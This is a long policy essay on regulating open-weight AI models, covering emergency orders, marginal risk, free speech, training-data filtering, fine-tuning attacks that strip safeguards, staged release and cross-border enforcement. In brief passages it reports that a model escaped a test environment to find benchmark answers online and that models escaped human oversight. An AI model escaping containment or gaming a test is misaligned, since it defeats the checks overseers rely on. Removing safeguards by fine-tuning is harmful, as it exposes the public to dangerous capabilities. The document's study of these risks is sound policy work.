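These rules would fix much of what was wrong with the June order against Anthropic. The Secretary would have to describe the danger, give reasons and state what would end the restriction. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, so they could no longer do it by sending a letter under the export rules.

An order could apply to particular "means or channels of access", so the Secretary could forbid a company to publish a model's weights while leaving its hosted service running. The company would lose much less than Anthropic lost in June, and officials might be more willing to use the power if they did not have to shut down a product that millions of people relied on.

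The same order would achieve far less after publication. Suppose a company publishes a model and its assessor discovers a week later that the model gives real help with biological weapons. The order would bind the company, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them. The company would have to take down its own download page and stop its hosted service. A cloud provider running the model under a revenue-sharing deal would probably have to stop too.

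But a stranger who downloaded the weights is not acting together with the company. The July text extends an order to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of a model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop the company from publishing a lightly altered copy under a new name. If a hobbyist in another country made such a copy, the order would cover it but would not bind the hobbyist. Trahan may have changed these provisions in the revised bill, but however it is worded, an order to the developer cannot delete other people's copies.

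Other proposals depend even more on the developer keeping control of its model. Representative Ted Lieu has sponsored a bill under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A developer that publishes its weights can shut down only the copies on its own servers. Lawmakers would have to either limit the duty to those servers or make it illegal for the companies covered by the bill to publish weights. California faced this choice with S.B. 1047, and the bill's final text limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled.

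### The case for leaving open weights alone

On 24 July 2026, the day after Obernolte introduced the first FRONTIER bill, more than 200 companies and organisations signed a letter in defence of open models. Microsoft and Nvidia were behind it, and the signatories ranged from Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI to Hugging Face and the volunteer-founded EleutherAI. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), argues that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier.

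Their arguments about security are more relevant to a release check. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can run and adapt themselves. They also argue that more researchers can look for weaknesses in an open model, and that if everyone relies on a few closed models, a single breach or failure can affect many people. The signatories concede that developers lose control of the weights on release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose prohibiting open weights, and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

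Most of this is an argument against a ban. It has less force against a requirement to test a model and wait a month, which would preserve nearly all the benefits. The real disagreement is over the request for demonstrated harms. A regulator can reasonably wait for evidence that a closed model is causing harm, because it can then have the company correct the problem, but the evidence about an open model may arrive only after thousands of people have the file. Pre-release tests can show that a model is capable of serious harm before anyone is harmed, but it is unclear whether such a result counts as "demonstrated".

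Many signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. That doesn't make them wrong, but their interests don't fully match those of a volunteer project, because a company of Microsoft's size could easily pay for an evaluation before release, whereas EleutherAI might not be able to.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, on the ground that Chinese laboratories have become the global default. This legal protection could be made conditional on passing tests before release. Developers would then have a reason to submit their models, and a court could examine the results if a model later caused harm.

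### Anthropic and the advocates of mandatory testing

Anthropic did not sign the July letter. It keeps the weights of its Claude models private and supports a legal power to block dangerous releases. Its version of that power became public in October, when Politico obtained a draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results.

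Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and said it arguably made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Anthropic's spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies". The dispute is partly about who should carry the risk of a mistake. A company that lost two models in one evening because of a letter has good reason to want a high bar for blocking a release. But "imminent" is an awkward test for open weights. The danger from a published model may take a year to appear, after somebody has removed its safeguards and worked out how to use it, and by then it is too late to block publication. A better test for weights would cover what could foreseeably happen at any time after publication.

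In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other consumer and safety groups asked for government-set standards and mandatory, independent evaluation before deployment. They pointed to models that had escaped human oversight that summer and noted that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Senators were already considering a similar proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, but would also override state laws.

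### Marginal risk

Much of the argument over open weights is about marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little risk because anyone can find a video, but one that could help a beginner troubleshoot the failed steps of a laboratory procedure might add a great deal.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess the risk that open models add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor names a specific threat, then works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The assessor then gathers evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily society could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. When they applied this method to earlier studies of misuse, they found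 that in most cases the research was not good enough to determine how much risk open models added. Some of those studies showed that a model could produce dangerous information but did not check whether a search engine would have done the same.

OpenAI used a similar comparison before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models but did not greatly advance what was available. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to publish.

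The result depends heavily on what the assessor compares the model with. Many current models add a lot compared with a search engine, but almost any new release adds little compared with the best open-weight model that people can already download. A closed model of equal ability is a poor comparison because its safeguards may stop most misuse, and the assessor needs to know what happens without them.

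Comparing each model only with the last one also lets risk build up. Suppose a beginner using the best open model available has a 10% chance of succeeding at some dangerous task, and each new release raises that chance by three percentage points. An assessor might well approve every release because each increase is small. After ten releases the chance would be 40%, though nobody had approved a thirty-point increase. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2024, and deciding in advance how much total risk to accept.

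FRONTIER's July text includes a version of marginal risk in its definitions. Help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it "is not publicly available". Another clause excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Under that clause, a developer could defend a release by pointing to a textbook, but not by pointing to a downloadable model such as Kimi. It might still try under the first clause, by arguing that anything a downloadable model can do is publicly available help. If that argument succeeded, one dangerous release would make the next one lawful, so it would be better for Congress to settle the question than to wait for a court.

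### How much time a national check buys

An American regulator can stop an American company from publishing its model's weights, but it has no comparable power over Moonshot, a company in Beijing. The benefit of stopping publication therefore depends on how soon someone elsewhere publishes an equally capable model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind frontier closed models on cyber tasks. Raschka's comparison in December, which used a general index, put the best open-weight model about three months behind. The estimates cover different skills and different months, so they don't conflict, and both suggest a delay of months rather than years.

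Refusing to allow publication of a model like Ergo's weights would achieve almost nothing. Anyone who wanted a capable open-weight model could immediately download a stronger one from China, and American users would lose a domestic alternative.

A refusal would matter much more if a company wanted to publish weights at the frontier. In September 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra, which has critical cyber capabilities, only as a hosted service. If the British estimate held for abilities at that level, an open-weight model of similar strength would appear between January and April 2027. By keeping the weights private, OpenAI would have denied attackers open weights of that strength for roughly four to seven months. A rule requiring it to do so would have had the same effect, and would also have applied to a less careful company.

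How useful a delay of four to seven months is depends on the danger. It could help a lot in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the hosted model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have an unrestricted copy. Lutnick did something like this in June when he let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 before the public got Fable 5 back. The delay is less useful against biological weapons, since it usually takes years to develop a vaccine or improve screening at every company that sells synthetic DNA.

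The lag also makes SAFE AI's timetable look slow. Its routine tests would begin after eighteen months, more than twice the upper end of the British estimate. By then, open-weight models would probably have surpassed today's best closed models, and only the emergency power would have been available in the meantime.

An international agreement could give defenders more time, particularly if it included China. Without one, officials should treat a national check as a head start for defenders and judge each case by whether anyone will use that time.

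### The First Amendment

Publishing a file is a form of communication, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require a licence to publish, known as prior restraints. A law that required approval before a company released weights would almost certainly be challenged on this ground.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no prompt review in court. The full court withdrew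 the panel's ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

One reply is that weights differ from source code. Nobody can learn what an author thinks by reading a trillion numbers, and the panel in *Bernstein* limited its ruling to code that people can read. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a court could well decide that this makes publication expressive, at least for a university or an institute like Ai2.

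The stronger reply is that, even if weights are speech, the government is regulating what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a website had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The court held that the program was speech but upheld the ban on posting it, because the law targeted the program's function, not any idea it expressed. A rule against publishing a model that can break into hospital computers would similarly target the model's function. The government would still have to show that the rule served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. A rule limited to models that had failed a specific test would be easier to defend than one that covered every model above a certain size.

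In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film censorship board, the Supreme Court held that under any such licensing system the censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and the applicant must get a prompt ruling from a judge. If a court applied those standards to weights, MONITOR would be the most vulnerable of the three bills, because a developer could not publish the weights until an official approved a licence. FRONTIER's emergency orders have time limits, and the Secretary must justify them, but 45 days is a long time to block publication based on a preliminary view.

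Anthropic's draft is probably the most likely of all to survive a constitutional challenge. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government would have to show a court that the risk was imminent, which is the requirement the draft's critics dislike most. A notice period might be a reasonable compromise. A developer would have to give the Commerce Department 30 days' warning and could then publish unless a judge had agreed to stop it. Officials would have time to test the model, but they could not block it simply by failing to answer.

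## Testing and protecting a model before and after release

A 30-day wait before publication is useful only if someone uses the time. Outsiders can test the model and the developer can fix some faults, but the most durable protection comes from the developer's choice of training data months earlier. Protection also has to be in the weights themselves, because the filters around a hosted service are not published with them.

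### Filtering the training data

After a model's main training, developers usually teach it to refuse harmful requests. The knowledge behind a refused answer stays in the weights, so anyone who removes the refusals can access it. Filtering removes text about a dangerous subject from the training data before training starts, so that the model never learns about that subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The team, mostly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. The simplest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A more careful filter used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Even that took less than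 1% of the compute used for training, so a small institute could afford it.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, but no better than chance on one form of the biology test. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material through fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while protections added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on ordinary text quickly undid one of those protections, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

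The result for ordinary text is especially useful for distributed development, because a hobbyist who adapts a filtered model for a harmless purpose probably won't restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. People who later use or build on the model benefit without having to do anything.

Filtered models could still use information supplied to them, such as a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject, helped prevent this, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right passage gains little from the model.

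Running 10,000 steps is also cheap. Casper and colleagues think an attack of thousands of steps might cost only tens of dollars. Finding suitable text is probably a bigger obstacle. Researchers used a fairly harmless dataset in place of dangerous material, and making it and its tests cost more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material would take more expertise. Filtering may therefore stop a lone amateur, but I doubt it would stop a government.

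The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Casper and colleagues leave open whether a larger model could work out dangerous knowledge from the harmless text that remains. Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably make a model harder to misuse, perhaps because writing abuse doesn't require precise knowledge.

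### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. Moonshot still tried to filter it for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which retells a Reuters story, the company removed cyberattack material from both the training text and the simulated tasks used to train the model.

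Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3. They also moved it from just above DeepSeek's model to just below, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. Moonshot is using marginal risk as a design target, which rises whenever a rival publishes a stronger model.

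The cuts seem to have reduced the model's useful abilities only slightly. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but determining how much the cuts lowered its score would require the uncut version's coding score.

The effect may have been modest partly because the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a great deal of further training, so it presumably retained whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Moonshot's scores are also for the model as released, and someone modifying it might be able to train some of the lost skill back into it.

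Outside testing in December suggested that the cuts were even smaller than they had appeared. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on simulated corporate networks. They performed about equally well on three networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 is one of the models that went offline in June because of Lutnick's letter. The institute calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level, which seems inconsistent with Moonshot's aim. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the model refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

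### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers try to make a model's safeguards harder to remove by changing how they train it. One approach simulates tampering during training and rewards the model for staying safe. Ideally, restoring harmful abilities would then take almost as much work as training a new model.

No method comes close to that yet. Casper and colleagues found that even the best methods last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when researchers other than their inventors attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Deep Ignorance* reports a much better result of 10,000 steps, but the team that built the defence also tested it, and acknowledges that other attacks might work better.

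A legislature could reasonably require developers of large models to filter some kinds of biological text out of their training data and explain how they did it. Requiring a tamper-proof model would not be sensible, because enough fine-tuning can undo any known safeguard. A more realistic rule would require developers to test how long their safeguards last under fine-tuning, which would also discourage them from advertising refusals as permanent.

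### Testing the model that an attacker could make

Ordinary safety tests measure the model that the developer intends to publish. When the weights are open, it is more important to know how dangerous someone else could make the model by modifying it. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release are the best-documented attempt to measure this.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They produced a version of the model that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Refusal training therefore offered very little protection against such an attacker.

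With further training in biology, the model improved on many tests but was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found in its own tests that the modified model performed about as well as o3, the closed OpenAI model used for comparison.

OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources before training gpt-oss. This seems to have had little effect, since o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such reduction, did about equally well in biology. The remaining half probably still gave the model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' simplest filter removed everything it flagged. If a rule depended only on whether a developer had filtered its data, the two efforts would count the same.

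Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned for harm, which if anything made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. A bigger problem is that such tests go out of date. Attackers who download a model today can use next year's training methods and tools on it, so a developer needs to leave a margin for improvements it cannot yet test.

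Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. A regulator could require large companies to run them, since there is a precedent, but hobbyists could not afford them.

### Releasing a model in stages

Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, write that selected security partners tested it first, more people then got access through an API, and Z.ai released the weights once safety evaluations were complete.

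Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. The British institute published its results on 8 December, too late to affect the release, whatever its testers had found.

Testers had more warning with Kimi K3 in July, when British and American government institutes examined the hosted model before Moonshot published the weights. But the hosting arrangements limited which tests they ran, and the US standards agency NIST says it based its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Moonshot published the weights even though the testers found, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

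Hosted access also can't fully show what will happen after publication, because people are still using a protected model. A developer can learn more by letting selected outsiders fine-tune a copy on its servers. Another option is to keep part of the model on the server and give users the rest, but this slows the model, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

The main drawback of staged release is delay. Researchers and small companies have to wait for the weights, and a rival developer may publish first. A fixed minimum period would reduce this commercial disadvantage, at least among companies under the same law.

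### What outsiders can inspect

Once a model's weights are public, outside inspectors can fine-tune it to see whether its safeguards survive, and can disprove a company's exaggerated claims about how well those safeguards resist tampering. The published weights also stay the same, whereas a company can change a hosted model between tests.

Testers can learn very little from a model's weights about how people use it, however. To gauge how widely people had adopted Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, looked at download counts. A month after release, the model had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage. But one downloaded copy can serve a million customers or none, and download counts don't show what anyone asked the model to do.

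The company running a hosted model can see those requests, but outsiders normally have to rely on its account of what they contain, so a regulator needs the power to demand the records.

When a model's weights are open, many companies can offer it, and each sees only part of how it is used. Willison (2026) noted that seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter when the weights came out in July. Each provider could see its own customers, and Moonshot could see only the users of its own service.

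### Monitoring use, reporting incidents and issuing fixes

Under many accountability rules, a developer should monitor how people use its model, report serious incidents and correct faults. OpenAI could do all of this in April 2025, when outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company restored the previous version without users having to do anything.

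In the health app example, by contrast, the man who ends up in hospital after taking the two medicines might complain to the firm that built the app. The company that trained the base model would not hear about it unless somebody passed the complaint on. Even if the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applied, the company could not report an incident it never learned about. As with the notices under S.B. 1000, a duty limited to known cases also gives a company an incentive not to look for them.

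A better rule would give the app's developer the first duty to report an incident, because it knows its customers and can preserve the conversation. It would report to the authorities and to the base model's developer, which would have to maintain an address for such reports and investigate credible ones. The duty would also suit the seven providers of K3. It would not cover people who run models at home, though some of those cases might be reported through a public page.

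Suppose the company then corrects the fault and publishes new weights. The app would still run a fine-tuned, merged and compressed version of the old ones. For the correction to reach the app, the first hobbyist would have to repeat the fine-tuning, the second redo the merge, and the volunteers compress the result. If any of them had lost interest, the app's developer would have to do the work or switch to another model.

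A fix is still worth publishing when the fault is accidental, because most people who run a medical app want it to give correct answers. It is nearly useless against deliberate misuse, since a criminal has no reason to install a less helpful version. Developers with a duty to issue fixes should therefore have to publish a correction, mark the old version clearly and warn the deployers they know about. Regulators should not accept a fix as a substitute for testing before release.

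### What developers write down

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, a much higher share than on the site as a whole. About 75% had some safety information, but only 21% referred to an acceptable use policy.

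The 75% figure is generous because the researchers counted safety-related keywords, so a card could qualify with a general warning that the model might produce harmful content. Such a warning gives the health app's developer nothing to test. A useful card would state which questions the model got wrong, how the testers asked them and whether the result changed after fine-tuning. Chae and colleagues also want cards to disclose whether a developer trained its model on another model's answers, because the new model may have picked up the other model's faults.

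A model's popularity had almost no connection with how thoroughly its developer documented safety. Who the developer was mattered much more. Meta and Google generally wrote more about safety than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Users evidently don't avoid poorly documented models, so market pressure alone is unlikely to improve model cards.

Companies that publish model weights are not always open about other things. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose. In 2025 IBM, which publishes weights, came first with 95. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also publish weights but scored 32, 31 and 26, below OpenAI's 35 and Anthropic's 46. The average score fell from 58 to about 40 in a year.

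Inspectors also need to know what a developer filtered out of the training data, and how carefully. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering but don't give precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. A short mandatory statement on filtering would take very little effort to write, and inspectors could compare it with the model's behaviour.

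### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published a risk management framework for the most capable open-weight models. Tse and colleagues went through an existing framework for advanced AI, looked for steps that assume the developer keeps control, and proposed replacements.

| Usual step | Problem with open weights | Replacement |
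|---|---|---|
| Test the model with its safeguards on | Users can remove them | Test the most dangerous version that a well-funded modifier could make |
| Allow more dangerous abilities if access is restricted | Anyone can get access | Set a lower limit on dangerous abilities |
| Check who the users are | The developer never meets most of them | Stage the release, then rely on hosts and deployers for checks |
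| Monitor use directly | The developer cannot see it | Watch for abuse of similar hosted models, examine public derivatives and share warnings |
| Withdraw a model that proves too dangerous | Copies remain | Hold back the release, because later measures depend on other people |

The framework then sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish a green model's weights in full, provided that even its likely modified versions pose an acceptable risk. They should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model and suspend a red one. Developers should repeat the relevant tests after a significant change to a model's training, tools or method of release.

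This is a sensible way to adapt a company's procedures, and the replacements generally come early enough to matter. But the framework does not specify how much lower the limits for open weights should be. Developers make an overall judgment based on the model, its likely users and how well society could cope, and the framework allows them to reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer that wants to publish could probably justify a green rating for a model that another would rate yellow.

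The framework also leaves out the danger of a model escaping human control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this worse. That deserves another look, since Constantin reports that K3 escaped a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online, and Moonshot can no longer recall the model.

The framework makes voluntary recommendations, with no penalties and no outside body to check compliance. Because Z.ai helped write it, customers and journalists can at least ask the company why a later release departs from it. The framework's publication does not commit Moonshot or DeepSeek to following it.

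The AI Act makes some of the same steps compulsory for models with systemic risk, and China may also impose stronger obligations. The week before Moonshot announced its cuts, Chinese officials proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting automated tools for finding software flaws, according to InternetUA. If the final rules treat a public download as an export, Chinese developers could have a legal reason to remove hacking skills from their models before publishing them.

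Buyers could make parts of the framework binding sooner. A cloud company negotiating a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot could require tampering tests and a minimum period of hosted access before agreeing to offer the next Kimi model. Moonshot would have a commercial reason to comply, and the cloud company could sue if it did not. This approach would not reach hobbyists who give their models away, because they have no such contracts.

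## Reaching developers who are abroad, anonymous or not an organisation

An enforcer who knows that a developer has broken a rule still needs four things before the rule has much effect:

- a name
- jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over that person or over what they did
- a way to deliver the order or court papers, so that the person can answer them
- something to put at risk, such as money, a business or the person's liberty

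Lutnick had all four when he wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. An American enforcer knows Moonshot's name but would struggle to get the other three. An anonymous hobbyist may live near the courthouse and own a house, but the enforcer doesn't know who the hobbyist is.

### Companies abroad

An American court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has enough connection with the place where the court sits. Selling subscriptions there usually counts. Posting a free file worldwide is a weaker connection, because the developer hasn't aimed it at anyone in particular. Delivering court papers abroad is also slow. Under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on serving documents abroad, a request to serve a company in China goes through the Chinese Ministry of Justice and can take a year or more. Even if the enforcer wins, courts in most countries do not collect fines for foreign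 regulators.

European regulators have had trouble enforcing the law against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU. France's data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022 for collecting people's photographs without a legal basis, then added €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not complied. Clearview maintains that EU law does not apply to it. When the Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, the authority said it was also investigating whether the company's directors could be personally liable, which suggests it did not expect the company to pay.

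The EU AI Act's requirement to appoint a representative in the EU, who can receive orders and answer questions, is meant to avoid this problem. But the open-source exemption lifts that requirement for some of the developers who are hardest to reach. Lawmakers could restore it for companies without burdening them much, since a representative costs very little compared with training a model.

### Kimi K3 and Washington

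Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July, as promised. American officials spent much of those 11 days discussing what to do about Chinese open models, but they had no power to make Moonshot, a Beijing company, delay the release.

By 20 July the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese AI models again. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, pointed out that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Three days later, Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that an official had accused Moonshot of building K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations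 would be "on the table".

The facts were in dispute even among Moonshot's rivals. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. A court could have examined the evidence, but officials made their accusations in the press and on social media, where Moonshot had no duty to answer.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes two of the options officials discussed. One was to put Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. The other was an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials also considered public warnings about cybersecurity and limits on government purchasing.

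*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Diplomacy may be part of the reason. Even before K3, an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

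#### Whom the restrictions would affect

The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, not what they may receive from it. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for it to buy American technology, but would not by itself make it illegal to download its Kimi model. Many American firms would probably stop using Kimi anyway, out of caution.

Financial sanctions would go further by barring Americans from doing business with Moonshot. Sharma notes that K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Sanctions would make such an agreement illegal, so Microsoft and Amazon could not lawfully offer K3. A student who already had a copy would need no agreement and could keep using it.

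A complete ban would have to apply to Americans who download or share the weights, since Moonshot is out of reach. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. For example, a December 2025 defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

The disputes over TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, suggest where a ban might fail. In 2020 two federal judges blocked an attempt to ban the app under emergency powers, partly because the law behind those powers protects the exchange of informational materials. In 2024 Congress passed a law that penalised American app stores and hosting companies for carrying TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The court relied heavily on the danger that China could obtain data about TikTok's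 170 million American users. That reasoning would apply fairly well to Moonshot's own chat service but poorly to the weights, because someone running Kimi on their own computer need not send anything to China.

American users would bear most of the harm from a ban. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware. Uren reports that this let the company go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. A ban would have denied Hugging Face that model, though the attacker could have ignored the ban.

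Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban on weights with the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have led to higher prices and less innovation at home. A ban would do similar harm to law-abiding businesses, but it would be less effective at keeping the product out, because customs officers can stop a car at a port but can't stop a download.

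A rule for companies that run K3 for others would be easier to enforce. K3 is so large that most people who want to use it have to rent access. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for dropping export controls that fail and focusing more on the firms that provide access. These firms have names and addresses, and they would lose customers if a regulator stopped them from offering a model. This is sensible as long as the rule concerns how a firm runs a model rather than where the model was made, since a hosted American model can cause the same harm as a Chinese one.

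#### What Beijing might do

China's government is the enforcer with real power over Moonshot. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) writes that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, but has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both open-source development and better measures against loss of control.

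Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown, because Chinese platforms already verify users' identities and monitor their posts, and the best models need very expensive hardware. He finds it more plausible that officials will act if cyberattacks using open models start to threaten Chinese interests. British testers have since found Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, which gives officials more reason to act.

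Uren and Sharma mention reports that Beijing is considering export controls on its companies' most advanced weights. In October, Chinese officials proposed limits on exporting some hacking technology, but Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. A Chinese limit would be much more effective than an American ban because it would apply before the weights were published. But Beijing would set it to suit its own interests. Officials might block a model's release for commercial advantage, or allow the release of one that mainly endangers people elsewhere.

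### Where export controls can still act

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint has to be a point where a company still controls something, and there are several candidates.

One option is to control the weights before they are published. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It did not cover open weights, because American export law does not apply to "published" technology, according to a summary in National Law Review. The only exception was for models derived from open weights with substantial further training. A company could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its weights, which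 would have made them available even to the countries the rule was meant to exclude. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. A future rule could treat publication as an export, but it would bind American companies and not Moonshot.

Export law might also cover a model's answers. An article in Just Security argues that missile designs, for example, are equally dangerous whether they come from a leaked document or a chatbot, so export law should treat both sources alike. The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam works, tested whether publicly available models could produce such information. A company hosting a model could at least filter these answers. If someone abroad runs downloaded weights, the answer may never leave that person's computer, so there may be no export and no company to block the answer.

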